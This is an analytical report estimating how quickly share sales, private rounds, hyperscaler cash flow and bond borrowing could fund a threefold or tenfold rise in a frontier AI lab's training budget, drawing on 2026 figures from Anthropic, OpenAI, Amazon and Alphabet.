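# How fast private and sovereign capital can finance a multi-fold jump in AI training budgets

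## What a training budget is and who pays for it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their day. A developer trains one by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model until it does well on the data and tasks it is given. The chips are expensive, and so are the buildings that house them and the power they draw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta can pay for their computing power largely with money from their much bigger existing businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI labs in the narrower sense, companies whose main business is developing frontier AI, and they have relied heavily on outside money.

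Whether such a lab could soon spend three or ten times as much on training depends partly on how quickly that outside money can arrive, and also on what counts as a training cost. People use "the cost of training" for four different sums, and the largest is hundreds of times the smallest.

### Four different costs

The smallest sum that can be called a training budget is the cost of one training run, meaning the chip time used to produce a single model. Good figures are scarce. Anthropic, for example, runs its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between uses. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, calls developing a cutting-edge model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition", which presumably covers both the final run and the experiments before it.

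Rental prices give a rough check on the cost of a training run. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh Patel cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. At that price, a lab that used a cluster of that size for three months would pay $2.7 billion. Patel puts the price at about twice the spot rate (the going hourly price for chips), so the same run might cost half as much on the spot market, though he thinks a lab can't rely on finding that many chips there. The three months and the cluster size are illustrative, so a few billion dollars for one run is only a plausible order of magnitude.

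A lab's yearly training budget covers all the computing it uses for training and research in a year, including small experiments, failed runs and models never released to the public. It excludes serving, which is the computing that answers customers' requests once a model is on sale. Training, research and serving together make up the lab's total computing bill.

The last sum is the capital cost of the data centres, which covers the chips and buildings that must be in place before training can start. Accountants call spending on long-lived assets like these capital expenditure, or capex. The combined capex of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. That money pays for much besides training frontier models, so neither the total nor the total divided by the number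 of new models is a valid measure of training budgets.

### A baseline of $12 billion a year

The best public accounts of a lab's computing come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, reported $8.95 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated the training part by subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

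The figure is a minimum, because Tom's Hardware made the largest allowance it could for free users. But "internal use" includes Anthropic staff using Claude for everyday work, some of which has little to do with research, so the true training budget could be somewhat lower. The Financial Times found that about 25% of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, which is close to the maximum of 27% that Tom's Hardware calculated.

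Doubling the half-year's $5.93 billion gives a yearly training budget of about $12 billion. A threefold rise would take it to $36 billion and a tenfold rise to $120 billion. Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2025, including serving, was $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, more than for the whole first half. If two-thirds of it again went on training, research and internal use, spending on those uses would be running at about $26 billion a year, more than twice the baseline. The two-thirds share is a guess and may be too high. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic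 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company also says that customers want more than it can supply, so much of that extra capacity may have gone to serving them.

The first-half figure is still the better baseline because its split comes from a worked estimate. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, that the total compute bill has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate near $40 billion. If that pace held and training kept its share, the training budget would triple from the first-half figure in about ten months and grow tenfold in about twenty.

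OpenAI's figures are larger than Anthropic's and less certain. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. That planned total also has to be split between training and serving. Patel cites an Epoch estimate that serving took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's computing spend in 2024, and he believes the share is now nearer half, if not higher. OpenAI's training budget for 2026 would be around $25 billion on his guess, or over $37 billion on the 2024 split. Either figure is at least double the Anthropic baseline, so a threefold or tenfold increase would cost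 OpenAI proportionally more.

### Buying against renting

A lab can buy chips, which means raising the full capital cost before training starts, or rent them, paying a fee as it goes to an owner that raises the capital instead. The owner is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud and data-centre company such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. Over the life of the equipment, the fee has to cover depreciation (the value that chips and buildings lose as they age), running costs such as electricity, and a return for whoever provided the capital.

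An example shows how far apart the two sums can be. The industry measures large sites by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, including up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. This is the price of a rental contract. The cost of building a gigawatt may well be higher, because the building and its power connection outlast the first customer's contract and the owner can let them again. As a round number, though, suppose the owner has to raise $30 billion, and suppose further that:

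- the site loses its value evenly over six years, which makes $5 billion a year of depreciation;
- investors want 10% a year on the money still tied up, which averages half of the $30 billion, so $1.5 billion;
- electricity, staff and upkeep cost $1 billion a year.

The lab's yearly fee is then $7.5 billion, and the owner has had to raise four times that sum before the first payment arrives.

The multiple depends much more on the life of the equipment than on the price of the site. At $50 billion a gigawatt, with the other assumptions unchanged, the fee rises to about $11.8 billion and the multiple is 4.2. If the owner of a $30 billion site wants its money back in five years, the length of Anthropic's leases with the chip company Broadcom for Google-designed chips, the multiple falls to about 3.5. Over eight years it would be nearly 5. Four is therefore a fair working figure.

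| Yearly training budget | Rise over the baseline | Capital that owners would raise to supply the rise, at four times the fee |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion (baseline) | none | none |
| $36 billion (threefold) | $24 billion | about $100 billion |
| $120 billion (tenfold) | $108 billion | about $430 billion |

At $30 billion a gigawatt the threefold rise would need about three new gigawatt sites and the tenfold rise about fourteen.

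These figures are for one lab, and they assume that every extra dollar of rent requires new construction. But most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier labs, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a lab with money can outbid other users for existing chips. Anthropic has done something like this with SpaceXAI, whose Nvidia chips it is renting for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is $37 billion a year, slightly more than a tripled training budget, although some of the capacity will presumably go to serving customers. Renting existing chips is faster than waiting for a new building, but it is expensive, as the third-quarter loss showed, and it works only while there are other users to displace. If several labs tried to grow tenfold at once, they would mostly be bidding against each other, and the capital column of the table would become the relevant one.

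Some arrangements fall between the two. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes Anthropic Direct, an initiative in which the lab buys chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres. This should hold down operating costs in the long run, but it also shifts some capital spending from the hyperscalers to the lab, which will need more money upfront for the same amount of training.

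### The path of a dollar

At Anthropic's present scale, customers pay for most of the training. The company took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its computing bill, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus at length, puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, which someone other than its customers had to cover. Anthropic's present revenue doesn't show who would pay for a training budget several times larger. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest labs as planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

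On 20 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had closed its initial public offering, a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees. The money investors paid for new shares went to the company. Anthropic had also planned for existing shareholders to sell alongside it, and any money paid for their shares went to them and will not pay for computing.

The company may hold the dollar for some time before spending it. Anthropic held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, most of what it had ever raised. Deployed capital includes only money already paid for computing, chips, buildings or power, so money in the bank does not yet count. The dollar becomes deployed when the lab pays a data-centre owner for capacity already delivered.

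The owner of the chips has usually bought them from Nvidia or Broadcom months before a lab pays to use them. It buys them with its own cash or borrowed money, which the lab's fees gradually pay back. A single training run therefore draws on both the owner's capital, which has to be there first, and the lab's rent, which follows over several years. Adding the two together counts much of the cost twice.

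Investors can also finance a lab's computing without giving the lab money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes a lender funding a company that exists only to borrow, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with Broadcom backing the debt. Anthropic still owes the rent, but the other company raises the capital.

The lab's promise to pay later persuades an owner or a lender to put up money first. Such promises are called commitments, but some are much more binding than others. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum of about $121 billion to Google and at least $110 billion to Amazon over the life of the deals, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI is much looser, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Promises to invest also vary.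 Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, while Google's further $20 billion depends on performance targets. Headlines can describe all of these as billions committed to AI, but none of the promised money is deployed capital on the day of the announcement.

Amazon and Google appear in that list as both investors and suppliers, so a dollar they invest can come back to them. When Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic can spend Nvidia's dollar on Azure capacity, and Microsoft can then spend it on Nvidia chips. A lab can train on those chips, but the dollar brings the industry no net new capital (money from outside the circle of AI companies and their suppliers). The two investments total at most half of Anthropic's commitment,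 so at least $15 billion has to come from somewhere else.

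## Selling shares: large private rounds and stock-market listings

A lab that needs outside money can sell new shares, either privately to investors it picks or to the public through a stock exchange. It never has to repay the money, which suits a business whose profits are uncertain. Investors can commit to a private round within weeks but may take most of a year to pay. A listing takes months to prepare and then brings in all the money at once.

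### How a private round works

In a private round, the company and its largest prospective investors first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the whole business is worth before any new money goes in. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Talks had begun well before the announcement, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the financing took months to put together.

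Lead investors settle the terms, and others then join at the same price. SoftBank and five other investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, led OpenAI's round. By 31 March, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed, smaller investors had added $12 billion, over $3 billion of it from individuals who bought through their banks. In total, the round raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

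When the round "closed", the investors had signed, but much of the money was still to come. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes an agreement under which SoftBank would pay $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Amazon's first payment was $15 billion, according to Verdict, and the other $35 billion depended on conditions. Without that $35 billion and SoftBank's July and October payments, OpenAI could have received at most $67 billion by the start of April. If Nvidia also paid in stages, OpenAI received less than that.

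SoftBank borrowed to make its payments. In March it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term money (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It drew $10 billion on 1 July to pay the second tranche (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). So the speed of a private round depends partly on how fast the investors can raise money themselves.

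An earlier SoftBank investment in OpenAI took longer. TechInformed reported that SoftBank committed to the investment in March 2025, paid $7.5 billion in April and the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. Three-quarters of the money arrived about nine months after the commitment.

### How a listing works

A listing starts with a long legal review. On 1 June 2026, four days after announcing a $65 billion private round, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It had not yet set a price or number of shares, and could still have decided not to list. Confidential review lets the SEC ask for changes before competitors and the public can read the document.

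Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, 21 weeks later. SEC rules then set much of the timetable, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* Anthropic could not start its roadshow, the meetings where a company pitches its shares to investors, before 10 November. Its June accounts would also become too old to use on 12 November, so it needed to add third-quarter figures.

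During the roadshow, the banks running the sale keep an order book, which records how many shares each investor wants. Anthropic and its founders first planned to raise up to $64.4 billion from the public, plus $26 billion from selected companies. By 12 November, investors had ordered about six times the shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Trade Barometer*. The banks were due to close the book at 4 p.m. on 17 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026).

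Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on Wednesday 18 November, above its range of $70 to $78, and offered about 19% more shares than planned. Trading began on Thursday, and the sale closed the next day. The process took just under six months from the confidential filing, but less than four weeks from the public prospectus.

Anthropic's share sale raised gross proceeds of $119.5 billion, according to its closing notice. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including $12.2 billion from the over-allotment option, which lets the banks buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. The private placement, a sale at the same price to seven chip and cloud companies, raised the other $26.0 billion. The founders received nearly $2 billion of the total for shares they sold, which left about $117.6 billion for the company before fees.

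The higher price, the extra shares and the over-allotment added $29 billion to the original plan in little more than a week. The 22 banks earned $550 million, according to Hughes in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. That is less than half of one per cent of the money raised.

SpaceX, whose businesses include the lab SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in its own listing in June. Anthropic's comparable figure is $81.3 billion, excluding its private placement. Neither figure includes over-allotment shares, which bring the totals to $86.2 billion for SpaceX and $93.5 billion for Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 29 May that SpaceX could begin pitching the offering to investors as soon as the following week, so the public sale took about a month at most.

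A listed company can usually sell additional shares faster than it sold its first ones, because investors can already see its accounts and a market price. But newly listed companies commonly promise their banks not to sell more shares for some months.

### Dilution and the price of a share

Selling new shares reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. The reduction is called dilution:

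dilution = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The new shares in OpenAI's March round come to 14.3% of the company ($122 billion divided by $852 billion). A shareholder who owned 10% before the round would own about 8.6% once all the money had arrived. At the agreed price, the stake would be worth about $73 billion both before (10% of $730 billion) and after (8.6% of $852 billion). The shareholder gives up some voting power and a share of future profits in return for part-ownership of the new cash.

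| Share sale | New money for the company | Post-money valuation | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 7.8% |

The November valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares Anthropic may still have to issue, such as those promised to staff. Hindustan Times gives a valuation of about $1.1 trillion without those shares, which puts the dilution at 10.7%. The lower dilution figure, based on the fully diluted valuation, is probably the better one to compare with the private rounds, because private valuations usually count promised shares too.

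Anthropic raised about as much in November as OpenAI did in March, but sold a little over half as large a share of itself. Across May and November, Anthropic raised $182.6 billion by selling about 14% of the company. OpenAI agreed in March to sell about the same fraction for $122 billion.

Turning the formula round shows how much money a given dilution will raise:

new money = dilution × post-money valuation

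A company willing to sell 10% of itself raises $85 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and $150 billion at $1.5 trillion. But the higher valuation doesn't make the buyers any richer, and they have to find the extra $65 billion.

By this measure, a lab worth $1.5 trillion could finance a very large rise in its training budget. Raising the budget tenfold from the $12 billion baseline would cost another $108 billion a year. If the lab rented its chips and paid for the whole increase by selling shares, it would sell 7.2% of itself each year. After three years at a constant valuation, today's shareholders would own about 80% of the company. At half that valuation, the yearly dilution would be 14.4%, and they would own about 63% after three years. A threefold rise would require selling 1.6% a year at the $1.5 trillion valuation.

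Anthropic held nearly $132 billion at the end of September, according to Hughes, and the November sale raises that to about $249 billion before fees. That would cover the extra $108 billion a year for more than two years. But Anthropic has already committed much of that cash, and much of its future revenue, to take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon totaling at least $231 billion.

### OpenAI's autumn round

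OpenAI tried to raise money privately again in September 2026, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. This would have diluted existing shareholders by only about 2%. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI then lowered the target to about $20 billion. OpenAI had given investors until 30 October to commit. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it had by then raised less than half of the original $30 billion.

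Large private rounds often have a first close, when the investors who have signed pay while the company keeps looking for more. At OpenAI's first close, on 6 November, investors wired $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI hoped to raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to find the rest and had given investors more time, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). The round was still open in early December, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il round da 20 miliardi frena dopo l’IPO di Anthropic*.

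OpenAI reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for a single quarter, so the first $11 billion would cover roughly two and a half months of losses at that rate. An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, but the comparison suggests that this round would help pay for OpenAI's existing plans and do little to multiply its training budget.

Investors gave the Financial Times several reasons for holding back. Some found OpenAI's finances opaque and worried about how fast it was spending, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). In September the company had also told investors that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it gave a month earlier. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that other investors doubted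 the reliability of its non-binding spending commitments. OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a favour to investors, which irritated some of them. An adviser to wealthy individuals said none of their clients wanted to take part.

OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue had risen by 70% in the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled. It also forecast revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Tripling revenue would partly justify the price, but investors already unsure about the company's revenue figures had reason to discount the forecast.

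Dilution had little to do with the shortfall. Even at its March valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI could have raised the full $30 billion by selling a 3.5% stake. A lower price would probably have attracted more buyers, but it would also have become a reference point for the listing OpenAI plans for the first half of 2027. Two investors thought the company might have to list below $1.25 trillion anyway if the market stayed weak, finanzen.ch reports. A company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore still run short of private money if it and they disagree about the price.

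### How much more investors could buy

Few private backers can invest enough to matter at this scale. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion, or 90%, of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March. Individuals supplied just over $3 billion. That leaves about $9 billion from the two dozen or so other institutions that OpenAI named, an average of less than $400 million each, even though they include some of the world's largest fund managers.

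A listing reaches many more buyers than a private round. About 1,200 institutions ordered Anthropic shares, according to Hughes, and more than half of them received none. Most of the stock went to sovereign wealth funds and "long-only" investors, which buy shares to hold and don't bet on prices falling. Retail investors (members of the public) received about 15%. A few very large buyers still mattered, and several placed orders of $10 billion or more. In WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital said his firm had asked for $5 billion, the largest request in its 20-year history.

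Institutions ordered well over $500 billion of shares, and the public ordered between $115 billion and $120 billion. IPO orders are non-binding and padded (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*), so these totals don't mean that investors have $600 billion ready to put into AI labs. An investor who expects to receive a fifth of its order has good reason to ask for five times what it wants.

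The share price gives a rough check on how much of the demand was real. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell by as much as nearly 15% on the second, to about $83. Investors with unfilled orders could then have bought at close to the offer price. If they had really wanted another $500 billion of stock at $83, the price probably wouldn't have fallen that far. Real demand beyond the shares Anthropic sold was probably a modest fraction of the unfilled orders, though two days of trading are weak evidence.

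Fund rules also limit how much one buyer can take. In the United States, a fund that calls itself diversified may put no more than 5% of its assets into any one company, across three-quarters of its portfolio. European rules for retail funds start from a similar limit. If every buyer put 5% of its assets into the shares, funds would need combined assets of $2.4 trillion to absorb a sale of $119.5 billion. That is far more than a few funds could manage, but the stock market as a whole could. American mutual funds may also keep no more than 15% of their assets in investments they can't sell quickly, which include most shares in unlisted companies. This helps explain why a lab can raise so much more when it lists.

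These rules mostly limit holdings of single companies, so a fund can stay within them and still depend heavily on AI. American technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares held by euro-area investors other than banks, according to Realtid's November summary of the European Central Bank (ECB) Financial Stability Review. A manager with a quarter of the portfolio in such companies may not want another large AI holding, and that reluctance will probably limit purchases before the rules do.

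The labs also compete for the same investors. When Anthropic filed in June, analysts were already arguing that there might not be enough demand for two large AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). In *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, Constellation Research made the same argument about three listings, including SpaceX's, and thought the third company to list would be badly placed. OpenAI evidently took the risk seriously, since it wanted to finish its autumn round before Anthropic listed. One investor in both companies later called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

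The evidence that one sale crowds out another is mixed. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion in June, and Anthropic still raised more in November. Investors may have held cash back from OpenAI in October to buy Anthropic shares a few weeks later. But more than 600 institutions got no shares in Anthropic's sale and presumably still had the money. OpenAI's round was nevertheless still open two weeks later. The main obstacle seems to have been OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation rather than a shortage of cash. A weak market alone cannot explain OpenAI's difficulty either, since Anthropic took its orders while the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American exchange, was down more than 11% from early October.

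A weak market can still make it harder for the next company to sell shares. SpaceX sold its shares at $135. They rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near the offer price by mid-November, so investors who bought near the peak had lost about a third of their money. Large share sales depend on buyers who expect to do better than that. They are easiest when investors are already enthusiastic, and demand can disappear within weeks, as OpenAI found between September and November.

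Companies listing in the United States had raised $258 billion in 2026 by late November, according to Bloomberg data that Hughes cites, passing the 2021 record of $195 billion. The ECB's estimate for the year is lower, at about $212 billion, perhaps because its staff finished counting before Anthropic enlarged its offering. Even that is nearly five times the $44 billion raised in 2025. The ECB expects the 2026 total, relative to the size of the US economy, to exceed the peak of the dotcom boom around 2000. It also notes that such waves of listings have often coincided with stock-market peaks.

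SpaceX and Anthropic raised about $180 billion of Bloomberg's total, or 70%. All other listings raised about $78 billion. Two companies can therefore more than triple the size of the market in a good year, but even the record total is only about three-fifths of the $430 billion in new construction that a tenfold rise at one lab could require.

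## The cash flow and bonds of the largest technology companies

Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capex in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is not far short of the $258 billion that all the companies listing in the United States had raised by late November, and Amazon can spend it without finding new shareholders. Hyperscalers' existing businesses are large and profitable, and a board can put more of their cash into data centres as soon as it decides to.

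Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it buys long-lived assets, is probably the fastest large source of money for AI computing. Managers propose a bigger budget, the board approves it, and the company orders chips and signs building contracts, sometimes before it tells investors about the increase at the next quarterly results. Nobody has to agree on a valuation or write a prospectus. The company pays most of the bills as the equipment arrives.

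Google and Meta can train their own models on what they buy, while a lab that rents from Amazon or Microsoft benefits less directly.

### From plan to spending

Amazon spent $128 billion on capex in 2025. In February it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that plan by 10%. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, more than twice the roughly $91 billion it spent in 2025. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* cites projections of well over $700 billion in 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, which implies at least $280 billion for Microsoft and Meta together.

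Amazon and Alphabet show how fast spending can follow a plan. Amazon (2026) reports its cash flows over twelve-month periods. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's quarterly capex and its growth rates, from which yearly totals can be calculated. The last column shows free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex.

| Twelve months to the end of September | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
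|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $151 billion | about $78 billion | about $73 billion |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $179.5 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion |

The two companies raised their combined capex by about $177 billion in one year. That is well above the roughly $100 billion of capital needed to triple one lab's training budget, and about two-fifths of what a tenfold increase would require. But most of the money went to other uses, such as serving cloud customers and, at Amazon, robots and satellites.

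Spending can also speed up within a year. Alphabet's capex was $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. To meet its plan, it has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth, 23% to 42% more than in the third.

A higher spending plan can reflect earlier orders rather than a new board decision. By September, Amazon's spending over the previous twelve months was already close to the $220 billion in its July plan, and it must have ordered much of the equipment earlier. Late deliveries can delay spending even when a company has plenty of cash, and CNA describes persistent shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres.

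Neither company has given a figure for 2027 capex, but Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that Alphabet's would rise significantly. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) quotes Jeremy Saltsburg of the investment firm Check Capital, who warned that $300 billion "could potentially scare the market". But if Alphabet meets its plan for the fourth quarter, it will already be spending at a rate of $252 billion to $292 billion a year, so reaching $300 billion in 2027 would take little further increase.

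### When capex exceeds operating cash

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The shortfall was $5.9 billion that quarter and $9.1 billion the next. Amazon's free cash flow fell faster, with its twelve-month total going from −$7.6 billion (advertising.gr, *Amazon*, 2026) to −$42.4 billion in a single quarter. Realtid reports that the ECB found free cash flow had turned negative at most hyperscalers this year. Microsoft is an exception, and its shares rose more than 5% after it reported results on the same day as Alphabet.

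A company can run out of free cash while making a large profit. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in cash on new equipment and buildings in the third quarter, but still earned $26.2 billion because its accounts charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against profit. The rest of the cost will reduce profits in later years.

A company can cover a shortfall by spending its savings, stopping share buybacks, borrowing, or selling new shares. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter and sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. After covering the quarter's shortfall, it had about $32 billion left from these sales. It seems to have raised the extra money for the fourth quarter, when it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short if operating cash stays at $42 billion and capex reaches the planned level. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the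 end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

Part of the third-quarter shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion towards an old European Commission fine and built up its inventory of its own AI chips, which it has begun to sell to other companies. Ashkenazi expects that inventory to keep growing. Analysts polled by Fiscal.ai expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

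Alphabet sold its new shares through an at-the-market programme, in which brokers sell small batches on the stock exchange at the market price. The company can start or pause sales at any time, without a roadshow or an order book. It raised $12.4 billion this way, more than OpenAI received at its first close in November.

In early June, Axios mentioned in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, but did not specify the type of financing. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds and shares in the third quarter, just over half of the planned amount if both count towards it. If the $80 billion was to come entirely from new shares, the quarter's share sales covered only about 15% of it. The combined $41.1 billion was more than OpenAI sought in its whole autumn round.

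### How much more they could borrow

Hyperscalers mostly borrow by selling unsecured bonds, which are tradable loans that depend on the company's general ability to pay and not on a particular building or batch of chips. A large company that issues bonds regularly can usually announce and price a new one within a day. The limit is how much debt it can carry before rating agencies lower its credit rating and lenders charge more. A simple estimate is:

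room for new debt = (yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation × debt multiple) − existing debt

Alphabet's third-quarter operating income and depreciation add up to $48.9 billion, or about $196 billion a year. For Amazon, we use yearly operating cash flow of $168 billion in place of earnings, though this is probably too low because it is measured after tax and interest. We assume that a high credit rating allows debt of 1.5 times earnings, although rating agencies also consider many other factors, and that each company already owes $100 billion.

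| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | $196 billion | $168 billion |
| Debt allowed at 1.5 times earnings | $294 billion | $252 billion |
| Existing debt (assumed) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Room for new debt | $194 billion | $152 billion |

If each board raised capex by another $100 billion a year and the new data centres earned nothing at first, Alphabet's annual cash shortfall would grow from $36 billion, at the third-quarter rate, to $136 billion, and Amazon's from $42 billion to $142 billion. If they covered the whole shortfall with bonds, Alphabet would reach its limit in about 17 months and Amazon in about 13.

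How soon the companies reach their debt limit depends heavily on the multiple of earnings they are allowed to borrow. With debt limited to one year's earnings, they would reach it in about eight and six months respectively. At twice earnings, they would have 26 and 20 months. An extra $50 billion of existing debt would bring either company's limit forward by about four months, while growing earnings or spending savings would delay it. Alphabet's $265 billion in savings could cover its enlarged shortfall for nearly two years before it borrowed anything, though its board would not want to spend it all.

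Amazon would probably reach its limit before Alphabet, since its capex was 125% of its operating cash flow over twelve months, compared with 89% for Alphabet. The gap of a few months between them in the example is weak evidence, because a better measure of Amazon's earnings might close most of it. Microsoft has positive free cash flow and should take longer than either to reach its limit. Meta is harder to place because it keeps some borrowing off its own balance sheet, including the debt for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

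Oracle, a smaller cloud company sometimes counted among the hyperscalers, is closer to its limit than Amazon. Its debt is already far higher than the cash it generates, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

### How bond buyers have responded

Estimates of how much hyperscalers have borrowed this year vary widely. The ECB counted over $200 billion of bonds in the American market. CNA, citing the data company LSEG, gives $279 billion by early December, more than 2.5 times the total for all of 2025. A German article, *Euro-Unternehmensanleihen*, also citing LSEG, gives over $370 billion by 4 November for the four hyperscalers and Oracle. This total is higher despite the earlier date, so the two LSEG figures must cover different things. The highest estimate is about a fifth of the year's borrowing by American-market issuers with investment-grade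 ratings, which are given to safer borrowers.

Investors have asked for somewhat higher returns on technology companies' bonds, as measured by the spread, which is the extra yield over a safe benchmark such as government bonds. In the three months to early December, as AI shares and bonds fell together, spreads widened by a median of 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. On $100 billion of new bonds, that would add $150 million a year in interest, which is trivial for companies of this size. Oracle's spreads widened by 178 basis points, which would add nearly $1.8 billion a year on the same sum.

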